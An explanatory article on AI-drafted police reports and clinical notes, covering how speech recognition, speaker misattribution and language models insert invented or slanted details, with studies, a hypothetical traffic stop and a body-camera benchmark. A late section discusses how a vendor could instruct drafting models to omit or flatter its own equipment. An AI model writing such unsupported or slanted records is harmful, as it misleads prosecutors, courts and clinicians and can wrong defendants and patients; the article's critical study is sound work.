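# AI-drafted police reports, clinical notes and other official records: how invented details get in and become evidence

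## What are AI-drafted records, and who relies on them?

An *AI-drafted record* is an official document that software drafts and a person then edits or approves. The two main kinds are police incident reports and clinical notes. Software turns an audio recording of a traffic stop or a consultation into prose, and the officer or clinician reads it, changes what seems wrong and signs it. After this *sign-off*, the text counts as the signer's own account.

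The software runs several programs in sequence. *Speech recognition* turns the recording into a transcript. *Speaker attribution* matches the words to speakers. A *language model*, a program that predicts likely text, then turns the transcript into a narrative. Speech recognition and the language model are separate AI systems, and the ACLU (2024), the American civil-liberties organisation, stresses that either one can make things up. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for people who work in criminal justice, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer explained that a police product may also pick out names, vehicles and places before the language model starts. He added that each company gives its model background instructions, which the company guards as a trade secret.

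A *fabricated detail* is a statement in a record that neither the source recording nor the signer's own observation supports. Most people in the field call it a hallucination. An *omission* is something that mattered in the encounter but is missing from the record. Correcting either error depends on the signer noticing it, and the usual concern is that signers will show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

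### From the body camera to the signature

Draft One is the police tool with the fullest public documentation. Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser, released it in spring 2024. It drafts reports from the recordings of *body-worn cameras*, which officers wear on their uniforms. The digital-rights group EFF describes Axon as the largest supplier of these cameras to US police departments. The steps below follow the 18 May revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026).

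Draft One works from audio, so the officer's part begins at the scene. Axon advises officers to say aloud what they see and why they are acting, to repeat what people tell them if the street is noisy, and to translate aloud when someone speaks another language, since the tool supports only English. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence system and speech recognition transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.

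To request a draft, the officer goes through a few screens, picking one or more recordings, stating the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and choosing a length from about 200 to 800 words. The software then goes through the transcript and suggests points to add, which the officer can answer by typing or speaking. An agency can also let officers skip the recordings and build the draft from their own narration. The software then produces the *first draft*, meaning its text before any human edit. By default this is in the first person, so it sounds like the officer even though the officer has not yet read it.

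The draft has a blank in square brackets, beginning with the word INSERT, wherever the audio lacked something the narrative needed. The officer must deal with every blank before the system will accept the report. Agencies can switch on further checks, such as requiring the officer to change a minimum share of the words. Finally, the officer types their name under a statement whose wording the agency can alter. In Axon's default version, the officer declares that they believe the report to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The text then goes to a supervisor or into the department's records system. A spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers there typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it and transfer the result.

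By default, Axon's Draft One does not draft reports on felonies or on incidents that ended in an arrest. An Axon representative told Police Magazine that officers should get used to the tool on easier reports first. Any agency can lift the limit, and practice varies. According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025), Oklahoma City kept Draft One to minor incidents without arrests after prosecutors urged caution. Boulder, Colorado, also started with minor incidents, but extended the tool to all incidents after talking to district attorneys. Officers there have used it in a violent domestic case and a sexual assault case.

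Truleo's Field Notes also drafts reports from body-camera audio, using templates that prompt the officer for details such as the names of children in a domestic call. The COPS Office reported that in early 2025 Field Notes ran on Amazon's Bedrock service and Draft One ran on OpenAI's technology, though vendors do change the models they use. Code Four, from a start-up of the same name, also works from body-camera footage. Axon's Form One fills in names, addresses and similar facts on a report form, and police in Lafayette, Indiana, tried an early version for seven months, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Some systems use no recording and instead have the officer type in facts or answer questions in a spoken interview with the software.

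An *audit log* is a system's list of who did what and when, and it may or may not include the text itself. *Provenance* is the record of a text's source recording, the software version, the first draft and each edit. An *AI-use notice* is a statement in the record that software helped to write it. *Disclosure to the defence* is the prosecution's duty to hand over material that the accused may need. How much the prosecution can hand over about an AI-drafted report depends on what the system kept.

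### In the clinic, and elsewhere

An *AI scribe* is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, Abridge and Heidi are well-known examples. The clinician tells the patient about the recording, starts an app on a phone or computer, and talks to the patient much as usual, but has to say physical examination findings aloud so that the software can capture them. After the visit, the software produces a draft with the usual sections: the patient's complaint and history, the examination, the assessment, and the plan. The clinician edits the draft and signs it into the patient's health record. Many scribes also draft referral letters or summaries for the patient, and some suggest billing codes.

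This work is similar enough to police drafting that one company treats the two as a single market. In its shareholder letter for the first quarter of 2026, Axon (2026) announced that Draft One was expanding into healthcare and that its sales were reaching into corrections, which covers prisons and the supervision of offenders. Social workers in English councils already use similar tools to turn recorded visits into case notes, and the UK Home Office has piloted a language model that summarises asylum interviews.

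### How widely agencies and clinics use them

No national register lists the American police departments that draft reports with AI. The country has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, each free to decide whether to use AI, and about three quarters of them have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Axon would not disclose how many departments used its report-drafting tool, Draft One, when the Associated Press reported on it in August 2024, according to Murphy and O'Brien (2024) in *Cops are using AI to write reports*.

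What exists instead is a scatter of partial figures, most of them about AI in general:

| Date | What someone counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Axon's bookings for its AI Era Plan, a package that includes report drafting | about $750 million | Axon |
| April 2026 | Share at an invited roundtable of 13 agencies that had formally deployed any AI tool | 83% | National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) |
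| June 2026 | Share of 1,975 public safety staff who had used AI, for any purpose | 22.8% | PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* |
| Mid-2026 | Agencies using, testing or evaluating the AI features of Mark43, a records company with over 300 clients | "dozens" | Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* |

None of these figures counts the departments that draft reports with AI. The money is the firmest figure, and it is large, at roughly a tenth of the year's $7.4 billion in total bookings reported in Morningstar's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company*. But the plan bundles drafting with translation and evidence review, and a department can pay for the bundle without using all of it. The roundtable figure is weaker than it looks. No whole number out of 13 comes to 83%, so the institute presumably counted the people in the room, who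 had accepted an invitation to talk about AI. PowerDMS, which sells software to public safety agencies, found report writing among the top three uses. Axon also advertises more than 500 agencies on Axon Assistant, but that is a different product from Draft One, so the number is little evidence of Draft One's use.

Local reporting gives a better sense of how widely police use these tools. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) described pilots from California to Hawaii in January, with San Francisco using Draft One for citations and lower-level cases. By September, KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) reported that "a small but growing number" of Michigan departments were using AI, and News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) found officers in New Jersey towns such as Mount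 Holly and Eastampton relying on it for incident reports. Most likely, drafting tools are now ordinary in some American departments, large and small, and still absent from many.

It is harder to establish how police use AI in Britain. The government launched PoliceAI, a national centre, in June 2026, with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for the 43 forces of England and Wales. But forces need not publish records of the algorithms they use, and only two such records existed as of 2025, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026). The study's workshop brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics. Of the five groups that rated the use of AI to transcribe or translate calls, statements and interviews, one considered it low risk, three medium risk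 and one unacceptable.

AI drafting is more common in clinics, at least by volume. Tierney and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reported more than 2.5 million uses in about a year at the Permanente Medical Group, a large physicians' organisation in California. In Britain, 28% of the 2,108 family doctors surveyed for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025) used some AI tool at work, most often for notes and documentation. Both figures are at least a year old and probably understate present use.

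### Why they buy

In a survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spent more than four. Many departments also cannot hire enough officers. An Axon representative told Police Magazine about a commander who had the budget for ten more officers but could not fill the posts, so he recommended Draft One to the chief instead. Boulder's police chief, Stephen Redfearn, pointed to the overtime officers were working to finish reports after their shifts when he asked the city to fund it.

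Police departments also use Draft One for reasons other than short staffing. Portage, Michigan, uses it even though its department is fully staffed for the first time in 20 years. Its assistant chief, Mike Collier, said in the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) that the tool gives officers more time in the community and makes them better at the job because they now say their observations aloud. An Oklahoma City detective told the COPS Office that Draft One keeps officers more accountable and had improved his own writing. But Ron Wiles, who directs the Michigan Association of Chiefs of Police, sees "a lot of pitfalls" and wants officers to take the time to vet every draft.

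Vendors have promised large but inconsistent time savings. Axon initially marketed Draft One as saving 82% of report-writing time, but in October 2026 it promised on its website to cut the time in half. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has spoken of potentially freeing 25% of an officer's time, or two hours of an eight-hour shift. A tool that halves writing time would save that much only for an officer who writes for four hours a day, as about one in seven did in the survey above. Even with an 82% saving, the officer would need to spend nearly two and a half hours a day on reports. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former officer, told RTI International that the 82% figure struck him as "implausibly precise", and his team's randomised trial found no time saving.

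In medicine, vendors market AI scribes as a way to reduce burnout. Clinicians commonly finish their notes at home in the evening, and vendors promise that the scribes will save them those hours and let them look at the patient instead of a keyboard during consultations.

### Who reads the record afterwards

A police report is usually the only written account of an encounter, and many people rely on it. A supervisor checks it first. In Boulder, the department also planned monthly audits to compare reports with the footage. A prosecutor then uses the report to decide whether to charge anyone, and with what. The defence lawyer receives it through disclosure and looks for weak points. A judge may draw on it when ruling on a warrant or bail. The officer will probably reread it before testifying at any trial, months or years after the event. The Federation of American Scientists also lists insurers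 deciding liability for a crash, investigators looking into a complaint against the officer, and officials compiling crime statistics.

Trials, though, are rare. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court put guilty pleas at 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. A defendant who pleads guilty, often in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence, gives up the chance to have a lawyer question the officer under oath at trial about each sentence of the report. Both sides instead bargain over the file. It may well include the body-camera footage, but an hour of video takes an hour to watch, while a report takes five minutes to read. So in many cases the report is the main account of events that anyone with power over the outcome will read. Axon's default limits therefore matter more than they might seem to. They keep the software from being used for felonies and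 arrests, where a plea has the most serious consequences for the defendant, but departments can lift them, as Boulder did.

A clinical note has different readers, and most of them were not in the room either. The next clinician relies on it for the patient's history, allergies and current medicines, often under time pressure and with no reason to doubt a colleague's signature. A billing clerk or software turns it into codes that determine what an insurer pays. An assessor deciding on a disability benefit checks it for signs of what the patient can and cannot do, so a passing line about walking without difficulty may count for more than the diagnosis. Courts also read clinical notes in negligence claims, custody disputes and assault cases where the injuries are at issue. By then, the consultation may have been years ago, and the doctor who signed the note may remember only what is written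 in it.

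## How does a detail that nobody said or saw get into a draft?

An invented detail can enter a draft at any point between the recording and the signature. In most products the language model works only from the transcript, so it can't check a mistaken line against the recording. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues described this problem from inside Axon in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), when 326 police agencies were piloting the company's drafting system. They wrote that noise from vehicles, bystanders and police radios garbles the automatic speech recognition (ASR) transcript, and that when several people talk at once, one person's words can be attributed to another.

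### What the microphone picks up

A body-worn camera is closer to the officer's mouth than to anyone else's. Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, ran police footage from Rochester, New York, through an open-source chain of programs. The programs often captured the officer's speech reliably but had more trouble separating civilians' speech and overlapping talk. This is a problem because the disputed parts of a police report are often about what the civilian said.

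An audio recording also misses a nod, a shrug or a bottle on the back seat. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a project of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Axon, reports that in early experiments transcripts missed physical contact, objects and what people looked like. An officer using an audio-only tool such as Draft One has to add all of these details.

The microphone can also pick up things the officer did not notice. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024), an Oklahoma City sergeant praised a draft that included a colleague's remark, which he did not remember hearing, about the colour of the suspects' car. The recording supported that detail, so it was not fabricated, but the same microphone would also pick up a television in the next room.

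### Words that nobody spoke

A speech recogniser can get a word wrong or leave one out. It can also add words, sometimes where there was no speech at all. The usual measure, the *word error rate*, is the number of these mistakes divided by the number of words spoken, so a rate of 0.10 means one mistake for every ten words.

Most of what researchers know about this comes from studying Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and anyone can download. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. They found invented phrases or sentences in 1.4% of the transcriptions and judged 38% of those harmful. When one speaker described a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that someone had killed a number of people. Whisper invented text more often when recordings had longer pauses, which put people with aphasia,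 a language disorder that often follows a stroke, at a disadvantage. Invented text appeared in the transcriptions of 1.7% of their recordings, compared with 1.2% for other speakers.

OpenAI updated Whisper that November. When the team reran the 187 recordings Whisper had got wrong, it still got 12 wrong. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the same recordings, and the team concluded that the problem was then unique to OpenAI. But the comparison was biased against Whisper, because the team had chosen those recordings because Whisper had failed on them.

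Later work has overtaken that conclusion. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to company earnings calls and marked every invented word in the output of seven leading speech recognisers, three of them from Nvidia. All seven invented words, in 21% to 44% of the recordings depending on the recogniser. The team deliberately chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Newer models that take in audio directly also invent words. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for such models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned "She asked if I had seen the movie" for a recording that contained no intelligible speech.

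Whisper's large-v3 version still produces text when there is no speech to transcribe. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* that it did so for 40.3% of 301,317 sound files without speech. Zolkepli (2026) found in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that it produced words for 62% of 42 clips of near-silence.

Zolkepli attributes the inventions to the part of Whisper that writes the text, which is itself a language model that the sound only guides. When the sound contains little information, the model relies mostly on the patterns of fluent text it learned in training. It also has no symbol for silence, so it can only stop writing, which it does badly. Instead, it often writes a stock phrase. In the 2025 experiment, "thank you" made up a quarter of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth,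 probably left over from video captions.

The most common inventions in *HALAS* included "thanks for watching", which is unlikely to affect a case, but also "okay", "yeah" and "yes". If a transcript of a police interview has an invented "yeah" in the pause after a question, readers will take it as the person's answer.

None of these figures is an error rate for Draft One or for any AI scribe. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that Axon's system can work with several speech recognisers, but didn't name them. A vendor can also add a filter to any recogniser, such as one that removes stretches without speech before transcription. In the 2025 experiment, the better of two such filters reduced detected inventions and repetitions from about 21% of noisy files to 0.2%. Training a recogniser to output nothing during silence is riskier, because it can also make the recogniser miss real speech. Zolkepli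 tested a Malay version of Whisper that had been trained this way. It produced words on only 17% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of spoken phrases, against 70% for the model its developers started from. Zolkepli's own retrained version did better on both measures, though it still produced words for nearly half of a set of real recordings without voices.

### A missing "no" and a garbled street name

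Words missing from a transcript can do as much damage as invented ones. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 consultations in which actors played the patients, then ran each version through Whisper large-v3 and a language model that wrote a structured note. Steady noise, such as office or traffic sounds, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes with at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk.

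Transcription errors can put false details into a clinical note. One patient said they did not see a larger circular rash, but the transcript left out the "don't" and the note recorded the rash. Another patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, but this became three or four steps. A third transcript included the sentence "I take Metformin", though the patient had never mentioned that diabetes drug. The word error rate counts a missing "don't" the same as a missing "um", so a vendor's accuracy figure is a poor measure of this kind of harm.

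Police audio also has its own vocabulary. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, tested three speech recognisers on Baltimore police radio. The best had a word error rate of 0.48, about one mistake for every two words, and it systematically missed the numbers that make up police codes. Radio sound is worse than most body-camera sound, but Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, found that a small version of Whisper had an error rate of 0.62 on body-camera footage, and 0.37 after they trained it on similar footage. Before that training, it transcribed "On North Ammon Road headed south" as "on Am south". It transcribed simple traffic stops much more accurately than crash scenes, although with six test recordings that is only a hint.

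Large commercial speech recognisers presumably work better than a small free one. But extra training may not help everywhere, since *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (2026) found that training a recogniser on one city's recordings could make it worse on another's.

### Who said it

A transcript can have every word right and still attribute them to the wrong speaker. In the Rochester work, the software began to confuse or switch speakers in recordings longer than about half an hour, especially when people talked over one another. The average video in that collection was an hour and a half long.

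In a clinic, attributing a statement to the wrong speaker changes what kind of evidence it is. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes a symptom that the patient reports and the software attributes to the clinician. If a patient says "The knee is swollen", that is a complaint to look into, but attributed to the doctor it reads as the result of an examination. The word error rate does not reflect this mistake because it does not measure who spoke.

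### From transcript to story

The language model tends to hide transcription errors when it turns a faulty transcript into connected prose. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a recogniser that writes "hypotension" (low blood pressure) when the clinician said "hypertension" (high blood pressure). The language model typically builds a well-formed paragraph around the wrong word instead of flagging it as a probable mistake, so a reader who skims the note will find nothing odd.

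The drafting software can also turn a remark into a statement of fact. CUNY's *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which an officer shouts "drop the gun" and the draft states that the suspect was armed, though the officer may have mistaken a phone for a gun.

Gupta and colleagues' own demonstration contains a real, though milder, example. Their research system asks questions about a body-camera video and merges the answers into a summary. One question was whether other officers were present, and the system answered yes because sounds and brief images "imply multiple officers". In the final summary, the voices and images "confirm" their presence. There may well have been other officers, but the wording became more certain without any better evidence.

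Other details get into a draft because records of that kind usually contain them. Police often write that a drunk driver had bloodshot eyes and slurred speech, and clinicians often write in routine notes that the lungs are clear. A program that predicts likely text will tend to produce such phrases, and more so if its instructions or extra training present typical records as examples to follow. In the ACLU white paper *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) quotes an Axon executive on the "law enforcement layer" that instructs the language model on what a good police report looks like. Outsiders cannot judge how strongly this layer pushes a draft towards typical details, because Axon keeps the instructions secret.

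Template fields can also lead a model to invent details. It may write something under a heading such as "Physical examination" even if nobody examined the patient. Similarly, a model given the word "felony" might write a narrative to match. Axon has dealt with this problem. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the details that an officer enters before requesting a draft, such as the level of the charge, do not affect the draft.

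In the last step, the officer edits the draft. This is the only step where someone who was there can remove an error, but the officer can also add one by filling a gap with a guess or with what usually happens.

### The officer who became a frog

In the best-known case of a fabricated detail in a police draft, Sergeant Rick Keel of the Heber City police in Utah told FOX 13 (*How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*) that a draft said an officer had turned into a frog. He said the software had picked up the sound of Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* dates FOX 13's story to 19 December 2025, and Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) brought it to a national audience.

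The speech recogniser in this case may have made no mistake, since the words were spoken, though only in a film. The error was to treat them as part of the encounter and then narrate them as events.

The story is less well supported than its fame suggests. According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Heber City's chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a frog in late October, before the city's own trial began in November. In his version, the draft came from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works, the film was "Harry Potter", and a magic book granted wishes. There may have been two such drafts, or one story that was later attributed to Heber City. The West Jordan version has somewhat better support because Sever described reading the report himself. FOX 13 named two products that Heber City was testing, Code Four and Draft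 One, but did not say which had written the line.

The frog was easy to catch because it was so out of place in a police report. Had the television been showing a police drama, the draft might have gained a threat or a second suspect, and neither would have stood out. Keel said the episode taught the department that correcting the drafts was important. Even so, officers there were using report-writing software by May 2026, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). Sever said a report that once took an hour now took about ten minutes.

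### An invented traffic stop

This hypothetical traffic stop shows how two small, plausible faults can produce a confession. An officer has pulled over a car with two men in it on a busy road late in the evening.

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Spoken words | The officer asks, "Anyone been drinking tonight?" The passenger says, "I had a couple of beers at the game." The driver says, "Not me," just as a lorry passes. |
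| Transcript | The officer's question is correct. The sentence about the beers appears under the driver's name. "Not me" is missing. |
| Narrative | "I asked whether anyone had been drinking. The driver admitted drinking and stated that he had a couple of beers at a game." |

The speech recogniser missed the driver's words "Not me" because of the lorry's noise, and speaker attribution assigned one sentence to the wrong person. Either fault alone would have done less harm. If only the attribution had been wrong, the driver would have seemed to say that he had drunk two beers and then "Not me", which is puzzling enough to make an officer check. If only the words had been missing, the report would have omitted the driver's denial but still identified the right man as the drinker.

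In a stop with 300 spoken words, losing two gives a word error rate of 0.7%, and the wrong name does not count towards it. Word error rate is the usual measure, and by it the transcript is excellent. The language model summarised the transcript faithfully except for the word "admitted", which police reports tend to use for such statements.

The officer's edit can then make the error worse without anybody lying. Suppose the draft has a blank for signs of alcohol. The officer correctly remembers that the car smelled of beer and writes that in, but the smell came from the passenger. The report now has an admission and what looks like independent support for it.

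A single fault can also produce the same result, for example if the driver silently shakes his head and the speech recogniser writes "yeah" into the pause.

### How small risks add up

Because a report contains many statements, a small risk of an unsupported detail in each one becomes a much larger risk for the whole report. If each of *n* statements independently has a probability *p* of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1% and *n* is 40, this is about 33%. For 19 out of 20 such reports to contain no unsupported statements, *p* would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one statement in 780. The 1% is illustrative rather than measured, and the formula describes the first draft, before anyone corrects it.

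The assumption that errors are independent is weak. In the hypothetical stop, the false admission would probably reappear as the reason for a sobriety test and again as the reason for an arrest. If errors come in blocks of four statements, a 40-statement report has ten blocks, and with a 1% risk for each block, the chance of at least one error drops to about 10%. But every affected report then contains at least four unsupported statements, which seem to corroborate one another.

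The formula also uses the same *p* for every report, although recording conditions in a quiet car park are very different from those at a crash scene. If half the reports have a risk of 0.2% per statement and half have 1.8%, about 30% of all reports still contain an error, but the share is 8% among the quiet ones and 52% among the noisy ones. A department that looks only at the average can therefore underestimate the risk in reports from noisy scenes.

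### Turning down the "creativity"

Axon's best-known answer to invented details is a setting that Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages the company's AI products, likened to a "creativity dial" unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users (Popular Science, *Cops are using AI software to write police reports*). He made a stronger claim in a webinar for prosecutors, quoted in Stanley's white paper: "We turn off all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts".

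The setting is presumably what engineers call *temperature*. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random. Temperature changes the odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A low temperature favours the most likely word, and at zero the software always picks it.

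Suppose the transcript contains nothing about the driver's eyes, the draft has reached the words "his eyes were", and the model gives "bloodshot" a probability of 60%, "clear" 30% and "watery" 10%. None of these probabilities depends on how the driver's eyes actually looked. At a temperature of 1, the model will write "bloodshot" six times out of ten. At 0.5 it will do so 78% of the time, and near zero almost always. A low temperature is useful because it prevents wild embellishment, but it can't supply a missing fact. Where a fact is missing, it makes the most common phrase more likely.

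Jiang and colleagues ran both their speech recogniser and their language model without randomness and still got the recorded rash and the unwanted diabetes drug. The 2025 study of Whisper on sounds without speech also avoided randomness by using a temperature of zero.

### Blanks and other checks

Blanks are a better remedy for missing facts, because they give the language model something to write other than a guess. In a demonstration for the Park Record, a Heber City sergeant showed a draft full of blanks for details such as a suspect's appearance and the state of the crime scene. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that having to edit every blank gives the officer the opportunity and an incentive to read the rest. (Agencies can also have Draft One insert absurd errors to test whether officers are paying attention.) However, an officer can delete a blank without filling it in, which leaves the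 detail out of the report.

The larger limit is that blanks mark only missing information, so they don't flag a fabricated detail that seems to fill the gap. In the invented stop, the draft would have no blank beside the driver's admission, because the software would have treated it as his answer to the question.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether the whole arrangement produces good reports from noisy transcripts. Twenty-four experts rated 113 pairs of reports on a five-point scale, without knowing which report in each pair officers had written with the system's help. The assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity did not differ significantly. The result is respectable for Axon, but none of the scores measures whether a report matches its recording. More coherent prose is useful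 if the facts are right, but it makes factual errors harder to notice.

Another approach is to require evidence from the transcript. Jiang and colleagues had their language model attach an exact quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant entry, had a second pass remove unsupported content, and then blanked any important field whose quotation did not appear in the transcript word for word. This made the notes safer in heavy noise. The method works well against details the language model invents, but it can't catch those the speech recogniser invents, because they are already in the transcript, as "I take Metformin" was.

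To catch those errors, a person or a program has to check the recording. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* proposes that the software flag words the recogniser transcribed with low confidence, so that the person checking knows where to listen. That would help, but such flags are unreliable. The best detector in *HALAS* found 59% of the Whisper transcripts that contained invented words, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

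Video could settle some questions that audio leaves open, such as whether the driver shook his head, and Code Four already uses it. But models that interpret video also make things up. Gupta and colleagues note that these models can fabricate events in longer videos because many of them sample only a few frames out of thousands. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a British benchmark for body-camera footage, counts unsupported events as a separate kind of error.

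### Could a vendor slant the draft?

All the faults so far are accidental. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (August 2026), the ACLU's Jay Stanley raises the possibility of a deliberate one. He points out that the companies selling these tools also sell much of the equipment that appears in the reports. Axon sells Tasers, body cameras, drones and licence plate readers. Motorola Solutions sells cameras, plate readers and face recognition, along with its own AI report product. Such a company could instruct its language model to leave its equipment out of a report or to describe it favourably.

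Stanley cites a precedent for the motive, though not for the method. A training slideshow from Vigilant Solutions, a maker of license plate readers that Motorola bought in 2019, recommended that officers leave the readers out of their reports when possible. He also cites Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests.

He knows of no case in which a drafting tool has done this, and he doubts that any company is doing it yet. Companies also have a strong commercial reason not to, because if an instruction to play down Taser use leaked, defence lawyers would have a reason to challenge every report the tool had drafted. But an instruction written without any intent to mislead, such as to keep drafts short or leave out routine equipment, could have the same effect on a case in which the equipment mattered, and the defendant would have no way to find out.

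Testing for a slant would be fairly simple. A researcher could take a set of transcripts that mention a Taser, swap in the name of a rival's product, and compare the drafts. But the researcher would need access to the software, which means getting the cooperation of a vendor or a police department that uses it.

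## How often are drafted police reports wrong?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a representative error rate for a drafting tool that police actually use. Researchers and police forces have mostly asked other questions. *From Weapons to Events* found that earlier studies of AI for body-camera footage had judged the tools on adoption and time saved. Two American departments routinely used a system for analysing body-camera audio without anyone assessing its accuracy. When the Royal Canadian Mounted Police tested Draft One, its spokesperson said the pilot would look at whether the tool reduced the time officers spend on reports (Unpublished, *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio*, 2026).

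### What it would take to measure

An auditor would need the footage, the first draft, the final report, and a reviewer who works for neither the vendor nor the department. The reviewer would split the draft and the report into single statements and check each one against the footage. Errors in the first draft come from the software, while those in the final report include any the officer left in or added. If a report says that the driver stumbled and the video shows him walking steadily, only the first draft can show whether the software or the officer made the mistake.

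The AI's first draft has been hard to get. EFF reviewed public records from agencies that use Draft One and found it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written. Axon's 2026 user guide lists a retention report for original drafts, so some agencies may now be able to supply them.

The judge also needs a third verdict, besides "supported" and "contradicted", for details that a camera can't capture. An officer who smelled cannabis is right to write it down, and counting such details as errors would penalise officers for reporting them.

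A sample of a few hundred reports could be enough. The usual formula for the size of a random sample is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*². If 10% of reports contain a serious error (*p* = 0.10) and the auditor wants to estimate that share to within three percentage points (*d* = 0.03), the formula gives 385 reports. At an hour of footage per report, one person could watch it all in about ten working weeks.

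An audit would have to include difficult incidents, because one limited to quiet traffic stops would make the software look better than it is. The Boulder Police Department tells residents that Draft One's narratives "can contain mistakes" and that their quality can drop when an incident is chaotic or involves a serious crime, when several people speak at once, when someone speaks an unsupported language, and in long interviews. The department uses the tool on all incidents, so the drafts may be worst in the cases with the heaviest charges. Customers have also reported problems with pursuits, traffic accidents and radio chatter, according to the ACLU.

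### The Surrey benchmark

Mustafa and Husain's own experiment, from November 2026, comes closest to an independent measurement. They collected 27 body-camera recordings from 16 UK police forces, which police forces or news outlets had published between 2017 and 2026. The recordings ranged from 26 seconds to just under 16 minutes and totalled 118 minutes.

The experiment tested whether AI systems could list what happened in a recording from its video and audio. A separate program first cut each recording into chapters. The system under test listed the events it found in each chapter, with their start and end times and the roles of the people involved. It also transcribed the speech and labelled each line as spoken by an officer, a member of the public or someone else. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the events into 16 types, such as Taser use, handcuffing and roadside stops, without adding or removing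 any.

The researchers used another AI model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, to judge whether the recording supported each event. They gave it the video, the audio and the description of that one event. To check its judgments, two annotators labelled 100 events by hand without knowing which system had produced them or what the model had decided. The model's judgments matched the annotators' final labels on 96 events. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 events that the annotators had found unsupported, but with so few such events, its true rate of wrong acceptances could be nearly one in five.

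The label "unsupported" also covered events that the recording only partly supported, events too unclear to decide, and duplicates. Of the 25 events given this label in the hand-checked sample, 15 had no support, five had partial support and five were too unclear to decide. The rates below therefore include milder faults as well as outright invention.

The researchers compared their hybrid system with three commercial or open models released in 2026 that process video and sound together. The hybrid used one program to describe the video, another to transcribe the audio, and GPT-5 to merge the results.

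| System | Event F1 | Reported events unsupported | Utterances with the wrong speaker role | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey hybrid | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

*Event F1* combines the share of reported events that were correct (*P*) with the share of real events that the system found (*R*). The formula is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), on a scale of 0 to 100. An event counted as correct if the researchers' reference list had an event of the same type and the two time spans overlapped by at least 30% of their combined length. A system that scored 63 on both shares would miss 37 of every 100 real events.

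The hybrid transcribed speech well, with about one mistake in 18 words, but it got the speaker's role wrong for more than a quarter of utterances. That figure includes lines it missed altogether. The scoring could also miss errors, because it checked only the speaker's role and not which person spoke. In the invented traffic stop above, where the passenger's remark about the beers was attributed to the driver, the benchmark would have counted no error, since both men are members of the public.

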